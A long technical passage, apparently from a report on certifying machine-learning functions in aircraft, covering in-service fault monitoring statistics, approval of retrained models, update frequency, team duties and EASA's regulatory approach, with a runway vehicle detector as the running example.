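Distribution checks can give an earlier warning than counting errors. If fog rises from 2% to 3% of approaches, 10,000 approaches will include about 300 in fog instead of 200. Chance would almost never produce a difference that large. Even if every one of those approaches had a vehicle on the runway, the expected number of misses would rise only from 8 to 12. With an unchanged error rate, the network would still miss 12 or more about 11% of the time.

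Range checks are simple for a few sensor readings but hard for pictures. EASA suggests a separate detector for pictures unlike the training data. Suppose one approach in 10,000 is unfamiliar in this way, and the detector flags 90% of these and 1% of ordinary approaches. Only about one flag in 112 then comes from an unfamiliar approach. The fleet of 500 aircraft would produce about 25 flags a day, which an engineer could review. If each flag also switched the function off in flight, crews would lose it on one approach in 100, and nearly all of those approaches would be ordinary.

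EASA expects the system to stay safe when an input falls outside the ODD, which may require one of the in-flight monitors described earlier. However, a truck of a new shape could appear without changing any of the conditions the ODD lists, so the manufacturer has to watch for errors as well as unfamiliar inputs.

### Detecting worse performance

Suppose crews normally report one minor fault per 1,000 flights. In 10,000 flights, the manufacturer expects 10 reports, but the actual number varies by chance. If faults occur independently, the probability of exactly k reports when λ are expected is

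P(k) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

These probabilities add up to 4.9% for k of 16 or more when λ is 10, and to 84% when λ is 20. An alarm set at 16 or more reports therefore sounds falsely about 5% of the time when the fault rate is normal, and catches a doubled rate about 84% of the time.

| Flights counted | Alarm at | False alarm | Catches a doubled rate | Catches a tenfold rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 reports | 2% | 14% | 99% |
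| 10,000 | 16 reports | 5% | 84% | Over 99% |
| 10,000 | 20 reports | 0.3% | 53% | Over 99% |
| 30,000 | 40 reports | 5% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A short count quickly detects a sudden collapse in performance, but detecting a modest decline takes a longer one. A manufacturer can use both, though this produces more false alarms. The fleet of 500 aircraft completes 10,000 flights every four days, so the alarm at 16 would sound falsely four or five times a year. The alarm should therefore start an investigation rather than automatically withdraw the function.

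Fleet-wide counts can miss a local problem. If the fault rate rises tenfold at an airport that handles 2% of the flights, the expected number of reports rises only from 10 to 11.8, and the alarm at 16 sounds about 14% of the time. Counting each airport separately would help but would produce many false alarms. Pilots may also get used to a fault and report it half as often, in which case a doubled fault rate would produce the same ten reports as before.

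This method is unsuitable when waiting for more cases of a fault would be too dangerous. Suppose the approval assumed that a dangerous error would occur at most once in 10 million flights. At that rate, the fleet would be expected to take about 110 years to have ten cases, and any of them could cause an accident. If one occurs in the first 100,000 flights, the assumption is doubtful, because an error that rare had at most a 1% chance of occurring so soon. The manufacturer should restrict the function after that first case.

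Counting less serious events can give an earlier warning. EASA wants manufacturers to collect data on near misses, which for the runway detector could include vehicles it recognised late. But if the network never detects a certain truck, there may be no late detections before an accident. Monitoring after release therefore cannot replace the evidence or fallback that a dangerous fault requires before release.

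### When to restrict or withdraw the function

EASA wants the manufacturer to set the measures, target values, alarm thresholds and evaluation periods in advance. As with acceptance criteria, this stops a company from raising a threshold after the number of fault reports has reached it.

European rules already require manufacturers to investigate faults in service and report potentially unsafe conditions. If EASA finds that a condition is unsafe, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order that sets the corrective action and a deadline. For the runway detector, suitable first responses might be:

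| Finding | First response |
|---|---|
| More minor faults, with no known cause | Investigate and leave the function on |
| Errors concentrated in fog | Remove fog from the ODD |
| A dangerous error with no known cause | Switch the function off across the fleet |
| Errors that began with the latest version | Return to the previous version, if it still suits current conditions |

The crew can usually return to their previous procedures when an advisory function is switched off. Switching off a function that the crew depends on can itself create a hazard, so the manufacturer should work out before release how the aircraft will operate without it.

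Few established practices exist yet, and EASA expects the best techniques to emerge from experience in service. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) suggested asking applicants how they will detect and manage drift, worsening performance and unexpected behaviour, but did not specify a method.

### Approving a retrained model

EASA says its proposed rules would not allow adaptive systems in safety-related uses, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Developers could then improve a model in such a use only by replacing it with a new frozen version.

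How much work the manufacturer must repeat depends on what changed. EASA's 2024 guidance covers several kinds of change but has no separate entry for retraining a model on newer data. The closest entry is transfer learning, in which developers take a trained model and train it further for a new or related task. For transfer learning, EASA applies nearly all its learning assurance objectives again.

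| Change | What to repeat | What can usually carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on new data (transfer learning) | Data checks, training, model verification, installation and tests on the aircraft computer | Some explanations of how the original model works |
| Same function at another airport | ODD limits, data collection and labelling, model verification, most of the installation work | The validation of the requirements |
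| New version of the training software | Training, model verification, installation | The data and labels |
| New processor | Installation and tests on that processor | The data, training and verification of the trained model |

A new processor does not change the weights, but it can change rounding and timing. New training software can produce different weights from the same data, which is why EASA asks for much more work in that case. Whatever the change, the applicant must confirm again that the data are appropriate and the verification is complete.

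Retraining needs this much work partly because better average performance can hide a new failure. Suppose a manufacturer adds fog pictures to the training data and tests the old and new versions on the same 10,000 approaches, each with a vehicle on the runway.

| Condition | Approaches | Missed by old model | Missed by new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 500 | 8 | 1 |
| Fuel truck at dusk | 100 | 0 | 5 |
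| All others | 9,400 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10 | 6 |

The new model makes 40% fewer errors overall, but it misses one fuel truck in 20 at dusk. A manufacturer that looked only at the total number of errors would overlook this problem and release the model. Training can change any of the network's weights, and some of those it changed to improve performance in fog may also have helped the old model recognise trucks at dusk.

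Training on pictures saved in service may weaken the model in ordinary conditions if the aircraft mostly records approaches on which something went wrong, because those pictures do not represent normal operations. EASA also warns that attackers could alter training data to change a model's behaviour. The manufacturer therefore has to check data from service as carefully as the original training data.

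A sensible approval procedure would be:

1. Record every change to the data, settings and tools, and keep the old versions.
2. Test the new model against all the acceptance criteria, including the separate limits for difficult conditions.
3. Run both models on the same inputs and examine every case that only the old model got right.
4. Test on some data that played no part in developing any earlier version.
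5. Install the model and repeat the tests on the aircraft computer.
6. Run it in the background on ordinary flights, recording its answers without using them.
7. Release it to a few aircraft first, and count their faults separately.

The fourth step is necessary because a test set loses its value if developers reuse it for every release. Running the new model in the background can quickly show how often it raises false alarms, because most approaches have a clear runway. Measuring how often it misses vehicles takes much longer, because few approaches have a vehicle on the runway.

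It is also unclear who would approve an update. European rules let an approved design company approve minor changes itself, while major ones need EASA's approval. EASA says changes to AI in an approved design may need new classification criteria.

### Frequent updates or few releases

The FAA writes that frequent offline updates "pose an opportunity and a challenge". A company can use data from service to find a fault quickly and judge how urgent it is, but it can update its model only as fast as it can show that each version is safe. The FAA wants assurance methods for revisions to be "sufficient and proportional", though its roadmap doesn't define what that would require.

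Faster updates shorten the time that aircraft fly with known faults. Suppose a fault causes a fleet to miss ten extra vehicles a month. With yearly releases, a fix waits six months on average, and the fleet misses 60 more vehicles in that time. With monthly releases, it misses about five. Security is another reason to update quickly, because EASA warns that a machine-learning system's protection against attack may weaken faster than that of standard aviation technology.

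Each release is also another chance to introduce a fault. Suppose one retrained model in ten is worse than the acceptance limit allows, and the tests wrongly pass 5% of these. A bad model would then be released about once in 200 releases, which is once every 17 years with monthly releases and once every 200 years with yearly ones. Monthly releases need far more test data too. If each release needs 3,000 new independent approaches, the manufacturer must find 36,000 a year.

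Frequent releases also leave less time to learn about each version. The fleet of 500 aircraft makes about 76,000 flights a month, so a fault that occurs once in 100,000 flights has a 47% chance of not appearing before the next monthly release replaces the model.

For minor faults, these figures support frequent updates, provided the manufacturer fully tests each one. The argument is much weaker for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, because no practical test would reveal a new fault that was rare but deadly. The manufacturer should update those functions rarely, with a full reassessment each time.

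A manufacturer can often restrict the function while it retrains the model, instead of choosing between a fast fix and a thorough one. If the detector fails in fog, the airline can stop using it in fog within days. This works less well when the crew most needs help in the restricted conditions, or when a security flaw affects every flight.

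## Changing how engineers, test teams and regulators work

A manufacturer can restrict the use of a faulty vehicle detector within days only if somebody has the authority to order it. Conventional projects have established roles for writing requirements, reviewing code and independently checking some of the work. A trained network adds jobs that these roles don't clearly cover. For example, the training images serve as the network's specification, but a company may let anyone on the training team add or delete them.

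According to *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023), many people who want to develop AI have limited experience of safety engineering and certification, and need entry-level guidance.

### Who does what

EASA's guidance sets objectives and mostly leaves the method to the applicant, so a company has to assign the new jobs itself. For the vehicle detector, it could divide them like this:

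| Duty | Who holds it | Independent of |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every data source, labelling rule and deletion | Data owner | The people who train the network |
| Keep the test set, run the tests and record each use | Test custodian | The people who train the network |
| Link hazards to acceptance criteria | Safety engineer | Whoever controls the schedule |
| Judge whether the conditions and tests are realistic | Test pilots and airline pilots | The people who train the network |
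| Refuse any version that lacks evidence | Release authority | The manager who promised the delivery date |

A small company can give one person several of these duties, as long as nobody checks their own work. The release authority should be able to block a version without anyone's approval, but should need someone else's agreement to waive a criterion. Otherwise the company has only moved the pressure to release from one manager to another.

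Safety engineers and pilots should join the project before data collection starts. A test pilot can then warn the team that trucks wait at the runway's edge at night, while the team can still cheaply collect pictures of them. A pilot who joins after training can only report that the network misses those trucks. The safety engineer can tell the labellers which distinctions matter, such as whether a truck is on the runway or just beside it.

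Testers should report failures directly to the safety engineer, with the model version, the conditions, the output and what would have happened if nobody had intervened. Developers need to know about these failures too, but giving them the pictures the network got wrong would let them train on the test set. The test set's custodian can instead tell them, for example, that the network missed 5 of 100 fuel trucks at dusk, and the developers can collect new dusk pictures. If they need the original pictures to find the fault, the custodian has to remove them from the test set.

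Separate managers do not guarantee independent evidence if the same contractor labels both the training and the test pictures.

### Phased and iterative projects

These duties are easiest to arrange when each phase ends before the next begins, but machine-learning teams usually work in a loop, training a model, finding its weaknesses and training it again. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2025), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), compares the W-shaped process with DevOps, a common way of combining software development and operations.

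| | W-shaped process | DevOps |
|---|---|---|
| Order of work | Mainly linear, with loops during training and installation | A continuous loop |
| Delivery | One finished product | Frequent releases |
| Documents | Extensive at every stage | The minimum, mostly comments on code and releases |
| Tests | Formal verification at each level | Automated tests throughout |
| After release | Outside the process | Operation and monitoring feed the next version |

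They propose combining the two. Everyone with a stake in the system first agrees on a concept of operations, a document describing what the system is for and how people will use it. The W-shaped process comes next, followed by release, deployment, operation and monitoring. The results from service go back to the developers.

An aircraft maker cannot release software as often as a website operator can, so Christensen and colleagues suggest two loops. Developers improve the system in a fast loop, perhaps with several rounds in a flight simulator. Only a mature version enters the slower loop of certification and installation on aircraft. An in-flight film recommender at DAL E could receive updates over the air, perhaps after a weekly check. Each new version of a collision avoidance system would need extensive certification, and installing it could take weeks to years if the aircraft had to wait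 for maintenance.

The proposal suits machine learning well, but the case for it rests on argument and on experience elsewhere, including an airline booking system. Christensen and colleagues say they cannot estimate how many rounds an aircraft system would need. They also acknowledge that the added flexibility means giving up a fixed list of requirements, so they propose keeping the high-level list fixed and letting each subsystem's detailed list change. Acceptance criteria that come from hazards belong on the fixed list, because otherwise a team under pressure could gradually weaken them without anyone deciding to.

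The fast loop also needs better records than DevOps usually keeps, including the number of versions the team has tried.

Airlines would also have a new duty. Christensen and colleagues note that aviation developers rarely receive data from service, and that the parties must respect passengers' and operators' privacy. An airline and a manufacturer should therefore agree before release on who owns the recordings, who may watch them and whether anyone may use them to judge a pilot.

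### The dispute over reinventing assurance

Engineers disagree about whether all this amounts to a new discipline. Kyle Ford of Collins does not want to reinvent assurance, and a 2025 panel took a similar view. The panel, described in Aerospace America's *Myths Busted! AI Systems Are Not Inherently Unsafe*, included Kim Wasson of Joby, Robert Voros of Merlin, Natasha Neogi of NASA and Darren Cofer of Collins. It listed as a myth the claim that certifying aircraft with AI would take "a whole new set of assurance methods", and emphasised familiar tools: clear requirements, traceability, hazard assessment and probabilistic requirements.

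On the other side, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* recommends new standards and certification processes for AI. *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation* (Kirov, 2026) also describes an effort by researchers, regulators and industry to develop new guidance. Kirov works for Collins too, so the disagreement is not simply between companies.

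Much of the disagreement over whether new methods are needed is about wording. Cofer sat on the panel that rejected the need for a whole new set of methods, but he also co-wrote the rotorcraft paper with Bezzecchi and colleagues, which reports that traditional methods are "not sufficient on their own". Both statements can be true if engineers keep the existing methods and add to them. Jean-Guillaume Durand has also supported both sides. *Formal and Practical Elements* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) says that the lack of a direct trace from requirements to code hinders the current way of certifying aircraft software. Two years later, Evans quoted Durand as saying that the goal is to apply safety engineering carefully to new kinds of inputs, not to rewrite it. Durand still wanted proof that training data represent the weather, lighting and geometry of the operational domain, a proof that no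 conventional software team has to provide.

Differences in risk level explain another part of the disagreement. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) found that a low-criticality system could meet every objective of the existing standards under certain assumptions about how its developers work. This is plausible at DAL D, where DO-178C does not require structural coverage, but it offers little guidance for DAL A, where the missing evidence matters most.

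Three real differences remain.

- **What proves safety.** Ford would judge the finished feature, whereas Wasson told the panel that people declare systems safe "based on the ability to demonstrate processes". These two practitioners both defend existing practice, but they would ask a development team for different evidence.
- **How much simulation can replace.** Jon Damush, who runs the avionics company uAvionix, told Ford's panel that certification cannot keep pace if it depends on purely physical validation. He wants "computational assurance", which includes simulation and digital models of the aircraft. An authority that accepted this would have to judge simulators as carefully as it now judges test flights.
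- **How to approve updates.** Durand hopes that developers could periodically update a trained model without full recertification, and says that regulators and industry still have to define how.

Ford's position is convincing for a cruise altitude adviser. It is much weaker for a camera system that detects trucks, because the team needs people who can judge data, labels and statistical claims, and conventional software projects have had little reason to employ them. Giving these people the power to stop a release matters more than calling their work a new discipline.

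### What aviation staff think

The largest source of evidence on staff attitudes is an EASA survey, which Berlenga (2025) describes in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*. It ran for three weeks, closed in January 2024 and received 231 valid responses. About 80% of respondents worked in technical areas of the industry, and 17%, or about 40 people, worked for national authorities. More than three-quarters were senior staff, and about the same share worked directly with AI.

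Respondents rated eight hypothetical uses of AI for comfort, trust and acceptance on a scale of 1 to 7. The overall average was 4.4, just above the midpoint, and trust scored lowest of the three at 4.28.

| Imaginary case | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI replaces an air traffic controller's role, with a risk of lost skills | Lowest of the eight (comfort alone 3.62) |
| AI monitors a pilot's body to assess workload | 4.18 |
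| AI assists maintenance | 4.36 |
| AI supports a go-around, in which the crew abandons a landing | 4.46 |
| AI works in a team with a human | 4.71 |
| AI allocates airport terminals to airlines | 4.88 |

The two remaining cases, speech recognition and assigning crews to flights, scored 4.43 and 4.56. Staff seem most wary when AI would replace or assess their work. In the go-around case, where the question was whether to let the system take over automatically, acceptance was the lowest of the three ratings at 4.27.

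Of the 231 respondents, 171 (74%) rejected at least one of the eight cases, although the report's summary gives the figure as two-thirds. About three-quarters would have done so even if each person had independently rejected each case with a probability of only 16%, so the result does not mean that three-quarters of staff oppose AI.

Respondents had much firmer opinions on regulation, and at least 80% wanted it in every case the survey asked about. On responsibility for a system that works with a person, they put the organisation that deploys it first (34%) and the human user last (13%). The gap was wider for accountability, at 39% and 6%.

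EASA recruited respondents through its own AI community and digital channels, so the sample may not represent the industry. This is a reason for particular caution about their preference for EASA as the main overseer. They also answered questions about hypothetical systems, and may feel differently after working with a real one for a year.

The European and international pilots' associations, ECA and IFALPA, have taken a clearer position. In their joint paper, *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), they insist that AI must support pilots and not replace them, and that training must preserve pilots' core skills. The paper states the associations' policy and does not measure what individual pilots think.

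There is less evidence about certification engineers. Researchers who interviewed 15 experts in AI and certification found that tools for explaining a model's behaviour could help developers discover biases and failures, but expected the tools to have limited effect on certification, which needs complete and correct information. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) combines expert interviews with a review of standards and identifies gaps in accountability, data governance and assurance after release. Interviews like these can reveal problems without showing how common they are.

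Test pilots rarely appear in this research as a separate group. No study seems to have compared the faults that reach service under different team structures, so the case for the division of duties above rests on reasoning and on aviation's experience with independent checks.

### How the change can go wrong

A company can create all the right jobs and still misuse the evidence. Four mistakes are especially likely.

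| Mistake | Warning sign | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a percentage as a safety argument | A report gives the accuracy without the hazard, the conditions or the number of independent cases | The safety engineer states which hazard each figure concerns, with misses and false alarms kept separate |
| Tuning to the test set | Test scores rise but scores on new data do not, or nobody knows how often the team has used the set | The custodian limits and records attempts, and keeps some data for the final version |
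| Relaxing criteria after a failure | The limit or the ODD changes in the same week as a bad result | Someone outside the project approves the change, and the team tests again on new data |
| Relying on a pilot who cannot act in time | The hazard assessment assumes that "the crew will intervene" but gives no time in seconds | The team measures ordinary pilots' reactions and designs for the slow ones |

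A system can be highly accurate and still be useless. If one approach in 1,000 has a vehicle on the runway, a network that always reports a clear runway is right 99.9% of the time but misses every vehicle.

Teams often tune to the test set without any intention to cheat. Using new data for each version prevents this, but repeated attempts still create a problem. Suppose 20 versions all miss vehicles at exactly the maximum acceptable rate, and each has a 5% chance of passing a separate test. The chance that at least one passes is

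1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The team can allow for this by deciding in advance how many attempts it will make. With five attempts at 99% confidence each, the total chance of passing such software stays below about 5%. For a limit of one miss in 1,000, each attempt then needs about 4,600 approaches without a miss, instead of 3,000. The extra testing gives a team using the fast loop a good reason to submit only versions it expects to pass.

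Relaxing a criterion can look like ordinary engineering judgement. Suppose the detector has to complete 3,000 approaches without a miss but misses two vehicles, both in rain. A manager proposes to remove rain from the ODD and count the test as a pass. If 300 of the approaches were in rain, the remaining 2,700 support a limit of 1.1 misses per 1,000, not 1. The manager also chose the new boundary after seeing where the failures occurred, so the remaining approaches are no longer a fair test.

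Sometimes a criterion is wrong, as the ACAS Xu researchers decided about one of their ten rules, so the company needs a way to change criteria. The approver can ask whether the reason for the change would have been just as good if the software had passed.

Even thorough reviewers can miss the last mistake because a trained pilot sounds like a strong safeguard. Suppose an automatic landing system detects a truck 840 metres ahead while the aircraft is flying at 70 metres per second. That leaves 12 seconds. If the system needs one second to confirm the truck and the aircraft needs five to climb clear, the pilot has six seconds to notice the alert, understand it and act. Even if a typical pilot takes only three seconds, this fallback fails 5% of the time if one pilot in 20 takes more than six.

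EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking whether the expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. Wasson said on the panel that a company cannot force people to understand everything about a system, so the system's design has to help them do what is needed. Skills may also fade. Respondents to Berlenga's survey were convinced that controllers who stopped practising could not recover the situation manually if the technology failed. The same could happen to pilots, so a manufacturer that relies on their reactions should measure those reactions again after a few years of service. If the slow pilots no longer have enough time, the system needs an automatic fallback or an earlier alert.

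### The regulator's own expertise

An authority needs people who understand certification, data and statistics to spot these mistakes in an applicant's evidence. EASA's September 2026 conference paper suggests that each authority ask what expertise, documents, audit access and test evidence it needs, and which parts it can review itself.

EASA recommends a contact point or a group that combines safety, operations, certification, data, cybersecurity, legal and human factors staff. It also recommends early technical meetings that bind neither side. There, applicants would explain the system's purpose, limits, data, human role and planned monitoring before discussing a route to approval. Authorities could then share what they learn, which would help smaller authorities most.

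Companies can supply some of the missing knowledge. Wes Ryan, who certified new technology at the FAA for 20 years before joining Northrop Grumman, said on Ford's panel that the FAA wants industry to "help teach the regulator" through one project after another. Damush pointed to a phrase used throughout US rules, "in a manner acceptable to the Administrator", which lets the FAA approve new technology if an applicant demonstrates that it is safe. Approval therefore depends heavily on how well FAA staff can judge the demonstration.

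An authority risks learning mainly from the companies it oversees. A firm that explains its test method to the FAA will naturally explain the method's strengths better than its weaknesses. Wasson called for a partnership in which agencies contribute deep expertise and an independent position. To stay independent, an authority could hire its own data specialists, or pay a laboratory with no stake in the product to repeat the most important tests.

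The laboratory could also keep a test set that no applicant has seen. It would have to add new pictures regularly, as with any test set that is used more than once with the same developers.
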